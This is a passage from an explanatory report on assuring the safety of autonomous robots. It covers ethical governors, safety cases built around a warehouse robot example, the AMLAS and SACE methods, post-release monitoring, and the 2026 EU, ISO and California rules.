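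### Whether "ethical governors" are impossible

An "ethical governor" only has to block each action that would break a rule and put a permitted action in its place. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen concluded that their theorems rule out such governors, but the theorems are about judging every possible run of a robot, which a governor doesn't need to do.

Keeping a robot within limits while it runs is easier than predicting what it will do. The robot R_X, for example, drives onto the road if its background program ever stops, and no general method can decide whether such a robot will stay off the road. But if a governor makes the robot stand still whenever the controller commands it to drive onto the road, the robot will stay off the road whether or not the program stops.

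The earlier argument, in which one robot sends another the opposite of whatever a checker predicts, doesn't rule out a governor either. A governor placed between the robots waits for the instruction instead of predicting it, and blocks it if it is unethical.

A governor can enforce a rule on any controller if two conditions hold:

- The governor can tell in time, from what the robot senses and remembers, whether an action would break the rule or make a later violation unavoidable.
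- In every state the governor allows, the robot has at least one action that keeps it within the rule, whatever the surroundings may do next.

Speed limits and "never leaves this area" usually meet both conditions for a wheeled robot. So does "never drives into a person", if the robot's sensors are reliable and the assumed limit on people's walking speed is correct. The governor can allow only states from which a simple fallback works, so it does not have to identify every safe state, but it will then block some harmless actions.

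The second condition is harder to meet for "always answers a call for help", because standing still breaks this rule. The governor needs a fallback that can answer the call, such as a recorded message and an alert to a human operator. It also needs a deadline, because without one there is no particular moment when it has to step in. Engineers can set one by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "answers within 30 seconds".

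Other ethical rules fail the first condition. One of the governors that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen cite was meant to constrain lethal action by an autonomous system. Under the rule "never fires at a civilian", the machine always has a permitted action, which is to hold its fire, but recognising a civilian is difficult. The rule "never deceives anyone" requires the governor to judge what a listener will believe. Whether a machine "treats customers fairly" may depend on a pattern across hundreds of customers that no single action reveals.

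Wiedermann and van Leeuwen are right if they mean that no governor can enforce every ethical rule, but their theorems do not rule out governors for particular rules. They also recommend building robots to be correct by construction, and adding a governor is one way to do that. Whether a governor will ever have to intervene is still undecidable in general, so engineers may be certain that a robot will stay off the road without knowing whether it will finish its deliveries.

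Rules that are easy to enforce individually can be impossible to enforce together. For example, one rule might forbid a taxi from moving while a person is trapped underneath it, and another might forbid it from blocking an ambulance. If an ambulance arrives on a narrow street after a collision like the one in San Francisco, the taxi can't satisfy both rules. The designers have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

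## How the evidence is combined into a decision to deploy

Someone has to judge whether a robot is safe enough to use. Proofs, trials and runtime monitors each support different claims about the robot, and none of them is enough to decide this alone. Engineers therefore combine them in a safety case, which sets out why the evidence as a whole justifies using the robot in a particular place.

### A tree of claims

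A safety case is structured as a tree, with a claim about the whole robot at the top. Below it are smaller claims that together imply it, and engineers keep dividing these until evidence can support each one directly. They attach every assumption to the claim that depends on it. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a different shape for each kind of element and a special mark for any claim that still lacks support. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the notation.

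Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot to carry bins through a warehouse where people also work. A learned controller chooses its route and its speed, up to 2 m/s. The robot has the monitor from the earlier stopping example, which needs 3.42 metres to stop the robot before a walking person reaches it. The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe near people in this warehouse. A short safety case might divide it as follows:

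| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Acceptably safe" means no more than one collision with a person per robot in ten years | Agreement between the company, its workers and its insurer | Judgement |
| B. The stated operating domain matches the warehouse | Survey of floors, lighting and working habits | Judgement, helped by measurement |
| C. The list of hazards leaves out nothing important | Workshops with staff, accident records | Judgement |
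| D. The monitor always leaves room to stop for a person it has detected | An invariant checked by a theorem prover | Proof about a runtime limit |
| E. The brakes and reaction time are as good as the proof assumes | Stops with the heaviest load on the most slippery permitted floor | Trials |
| F. The laser scanner detects people in time | 3,000 approaches without a miss | Trials |
| G. The robot stops if its wheels slip or its scans stop arriving | Checks on board, tested by causing each fault | Runtime limit and trials |

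These claims cover only collisions. Falling bins and battery fires would need their own branches. None of the claims is about which route the robot will take, so the company can make the whole argument without being able to predict what the learned controller will do.

The tree also helps engineers find the weakest support. Suppose the robot has to brake for a person 10,000 times a year. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 detections without a miss show with 95 per cent confidence only that the scanner misses fewer than one person in 1,000. It could still miss up to ten people a year, which is far above the target even if most of them step aside. The proof doesn't help because it covers only people the scanner has detected. For the brakes, engineers can rely on measured margins and well-understood physics as well as the number of successful stops.

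A second scanner of a different type could close the gap. If it misses no more than one person in 100, and the two scanners' misses are independent, both will miss the same person at most once in 100,000 times, or once in ten years, which just meets the target. But if both scanners have trouble detecting dark clothing, the second may add very little. The safety case therefore needs the further claim that the scanners fail independently, and the trials have to include the people both are most likely to miss.

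*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar runtime check in a simulated warehouse, where a monitor compared the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker with limits derived from standards for robots that work with people.

### Guidance for learned components and whole robots

If the warehouse robot detected people with a camera and a neural network, claim F would need more than a count of successes. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

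1. Define what the learned component does in the robot, and how its errors could hurt somebody.
2. Turn the robot's safety requirements into measurable requirements for the component.
3. Justify the data used for training and testing.
4. Justify the training method and the choice of model.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Check that it still meets its requirements once it is installed in the robot.

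AMLAS goes beyond conventional practice mainly in its treatment of data. For a learned component, examples replace much of the detailed specification, so engineers must justify the examples as they would a specification. The verification data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that detects stop signs. They add simulated fog until the network no longer meets its requirement. Engineers would then have to show that fog on the real road stays below that level. The car's computer runs a compressed version of the network, with less precise numbers, so the engineers repeat the verification on that computer.

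York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole robot. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a company already follows a conventional safety process and describes what autonomy adds to it. Engineers must describe the operating domain and argue that the description is good enough. For example, a description that lists "doors" but not their materials could miss translucent ones, which a laser scanner may fail to detect. Engineers must also describe each hazard as a combination of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the robot. In the warehouse, one example is a worker crossing an aisle, a tall pallet hiding the worker, and the robot deciding to overtake.

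SACE also requires a separate argument that the robot remains safe outside its operating domain. Engineers must show that the robot can recognise the boundary, cross it safely and follow a suitable fallback on the other side. But SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and does not cover safety work after release or the risks of several robots working together. Developers who followed SACE alone might therefore overlook a weakness shared by many robots, such as the queue for Waymo's remote assistants.

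UL 4600 is an American standard for driverless vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes the addition of driverless lorries. The standard requires a safety case that covers subjects such as risk analysis, testing, data and the reliability of engineers' tools. It also includes long lists of prompts to help engineers notice what they have left out. However, UL states that the standard sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk. GlobalSpec's summary describes the standard's requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so an assessor still has to judge whether the argument is convincing.

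Designers get much more specific instructions from *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a set of recommendations for hazardous sites from RAIN, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry. It recommends that developers:

- place a "governor" that they can analyse between any unpredictable component and the motors;
- keep existing physical barriers at first, as a last line of defence;
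- keep remote control as a backup;
- use opaque machine learning only where it is necessary;
- avoid learning after deployment unless it is absolutely necessary.

The same document says that people should not go near a robot until somebody has shown that it cannot harm them under any circumstances, including failures. This requirement is reasonable in a radioactive cell, where the robot is there to keep people out. The warehouse robot could hardly meet it, because a scanner can always miss somebody. A warehouse that kept people away from its robots would lose much of their benefit.

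### Confirmation bias, false precision and missing hazards

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the machine is safe, so they may look harder for evidence that it is than for evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's public review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. One accident doesn't show how common this bias is, but it shows that even a large and expensive safety case can fail to make people question whether the machine is safe.

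Supporters of safety cases reply that reviewers can deliberately attack the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, recommend recording "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be false) and answering each one. AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development, and Paterson and colleagues recommend gathering verification data with "an adversarial mindset". These measures should help, provided reviewers can see all the evidence and have the authority to delay release.

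Engineers risk false precision when they put a number on their confidence in each claim and combine the numbers. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident in each of the seven claims about the warehouse robot. If the claims are independent, their confidence that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. But the figure for the scanner may come from 3,000 trials, while the one for the hazard list is somebody's opinion. Multiplying the figures hides this difference, and the claims may not be independent.

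Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. They found little evidence that any of these methods gives trustworthy results, and showed that the methods can produce implausible ones. A calculation can still help engineers decide which claim most needs further evidence, but it is a poor basis for the decision to deploy.

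The most serious weakness is probably a hazard missing from the list, because good evidence about the listed hazards will not reveal it. If the warehouse robot's scanner looks straight ahead at knee height, the robot may pass 3,000 trials with people standing up and still miss a worker who has collapsed on the floor. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification often assumes that the hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that they will not change during the system's life. All three assumptions may be false for a complex autonomous robot.

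Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can describe every situation on a city street in detail, and say that robots therefore need to cope safely with unplanned events. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* likewise warns that fully defining a complex operating context may be intractable, and recommends refining the definition repeatedly. A safety case at least lets a reviewer challenge the list of hazards. For example, a warehouse worker who saw the list might well ask whether it covers a colleague on the floor.

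There is much less evidence on whether these methods reduce accidents. Teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts. These applications show that people can carry out the method, but not that the resulting systems are safer than they would be without it. Paterson and colleagues claim only that published studies give some evidence that the method is applicable, mostly for systems that learned from labelled examples, and they are still evaluating its effectiveness.

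### Keeping the case up to date after release

A robot that was acceptably safe when it was released may not stay so. Smith describes a safety case as a way to show that a system has crossed a threshold of acceptable risk, and notes that an accident, a new setting or a connection to another system can make the risk unacceptable again. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues on a series of American workshops, similarly concludes that assurance depends on context and is "not once and for all".

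A company can limit the harm from mistakes in its safety case by introducing the robot in stages. The *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* suggest starting with a robot under remote control and automating its tasks a few at a time. For decisions that matter to safety, the software can first advise a human operator. The warehouse company could run its robots behind a fence for a month, then among trained staff, and only then among everyone.

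Near misses can reveal trouble sooner than accidents. Suppose the company has 20 robots, which together brake for people 200,000 times a year. If the main scanner misses one person in 1,000, the second scanner on its own will have to stop a robot about 200 times a year, or roughly four times a week. At the rates in the safety case, both scanners will miss the same person only about twice a year. If the company logs every person that only the second scanner detected, it can notice within weeks that the main scanner is getting worse, whereas it might take years to notice from collisions. The log won't include people that both scanners missed, so the company still needs workers to report incidents.

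These records are most useful if the company decides beforehand how they would affect the safety case. For example, if the second scanner alone detected ten people in a week, that would cast doubt on claim F, and the robots would have to slow down until engineers had found out why. An incident report from another warehouse could undermine claim C. Paterson and colleagues distinguish this kind of review, which checks whether the requirements are still right, from monitoring whether the component meets them. They cite a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it classified a sample correctly but did not mark all the relevant tissue on the map it produced. The designers had not identified this hazard, so the team had to re-examine its original hazard analysis.

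Software updates need a similar review. AMLAS applies its deployment stage to every update to the component, and RAIN's principles call for checking each modification against the original design and verification evidence.

### Robots that check their own certification

The robot could do some of this review itself. Fisher and colleagues propose giving it a "safety model", taken from its safety case, which describes the limits within which assessors approved it, and a "self model", which describes how its parts should behave. By comparing both models with what is happening, the robot can detect that it has left those limits or is about to. For instance, if a sensor reports ten times a second instead of 20, the robot can ignore it, rely on other sensors or alert an operator. Wrong readings that arrive on time are harder to detect.

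They call this self-certification, though the robot only checks whether the conditions of its existing certificate still hold. The warehouse robot could measure its braking at every stop. If the braking fell from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s², the proof behind claim D would no longer apply at full speed. The robot could then limit itself to 1.2 m/s, and it would need about 3.3 metres to stop for a walking person, slightly less than before. Assessors would have to approve this response in advance. The robot couldn't detect a hazard missing from the safety case, because its safety model would omit it too.

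A robot that certifies itself could also report that it is safe when it is dangerous, because of a fault in how it measures its own braking. Engineers can verify the program that takes the measurement, but the verification tool may have faults too. The *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* advise engineers to consider how each tool could fail and how much harm that would do. For example, a simulator might model friction incorrectly. Where the consequences are serious, engineers can avoid the parts of a tool known to be unreliable, repeat the work with an independent technique, or compare the results of two accredited tools.

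Every checker is fallible, but errors are less likely to get through several checkers that fail in different ways. The same is true of human assessors. An outside assessor may notice problems that the developers have stopped noticing, but one paid by the manufacturer has some reason to be lenient. Fisher and colleagues stress that certification is a legal judgement that the risk is acceptable, not a guarantee that the system is safe.

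### The rules in December 2026

A robot sold in the European Union must comply with EU machinery law. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Among its requirements, stop controls must take priority over start controls, and a failure of power or communications must not prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. A machine may stay powered while stopped if it monitors and maintains the stop, which matters for humanoids that fall when the power is cut.

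Under the Regulation, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. A person detector that kept learning in the warehouse would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a frozen one would. Cristal Standards (2025) argue that it would, because its behaviour evolved during training. This is one commentator's opinion, and a manufacturer could reasonably reply that a frozen network no longer evolves.

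The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to apply directly to many machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in July. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, so the law will then cover more of a robot's working life.

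ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on the force and pressure a robot may apply to different parts of the body. Engineers can use instruments to check whether a robot stays within these limits. But BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves about, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance.

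ISO is preparing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which had reached committee draft by June 2026. It covers legged and wheeled robots that may fall over without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. Novanta, a company helping to develop the standard, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable.

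California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy driverless cars. Under the state's 2018 deployment rules, a manufacturer had to describe its testing and certify that, based on the results, it was satisfied that its cars were safe for public roads. The decision to allow deployment therefore depended heavily on the manufacturer's own judgement. The cars' behaviour on the road matters more once they are in service, as the department's freeway ban on Waymo shows.

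These rules and methods differ in how far they demand evidence of what a robot does:

| Rule or method | What a developer has to show | Does it set limits on behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | That the machine meets the safety requirements, with documents to support this | Yes, mostly in general terms such as stopping safely |
| ISO 10218:2025 | That the robot and its installation meet technical requirements | Yes, including measurable limits on contact |
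| ISO 25785-1 | Not settled, as the standard is a draft | Not settled |
| California's 2018 deployment rules | Test results and the manufacturer's certification | No general pass mark, but the department can restrict cars that behave dangerously |
| UL 4600 | A well-supported safety case | No |
| AMLAS and SACE | A documented process, and evidence that the system meets its own safety requirements | No, the developer has to bring the limits |
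| RAIN principles | Sound design, and evidence from several kinds of verification | Yes, no harm to people nearby, even after a failure |
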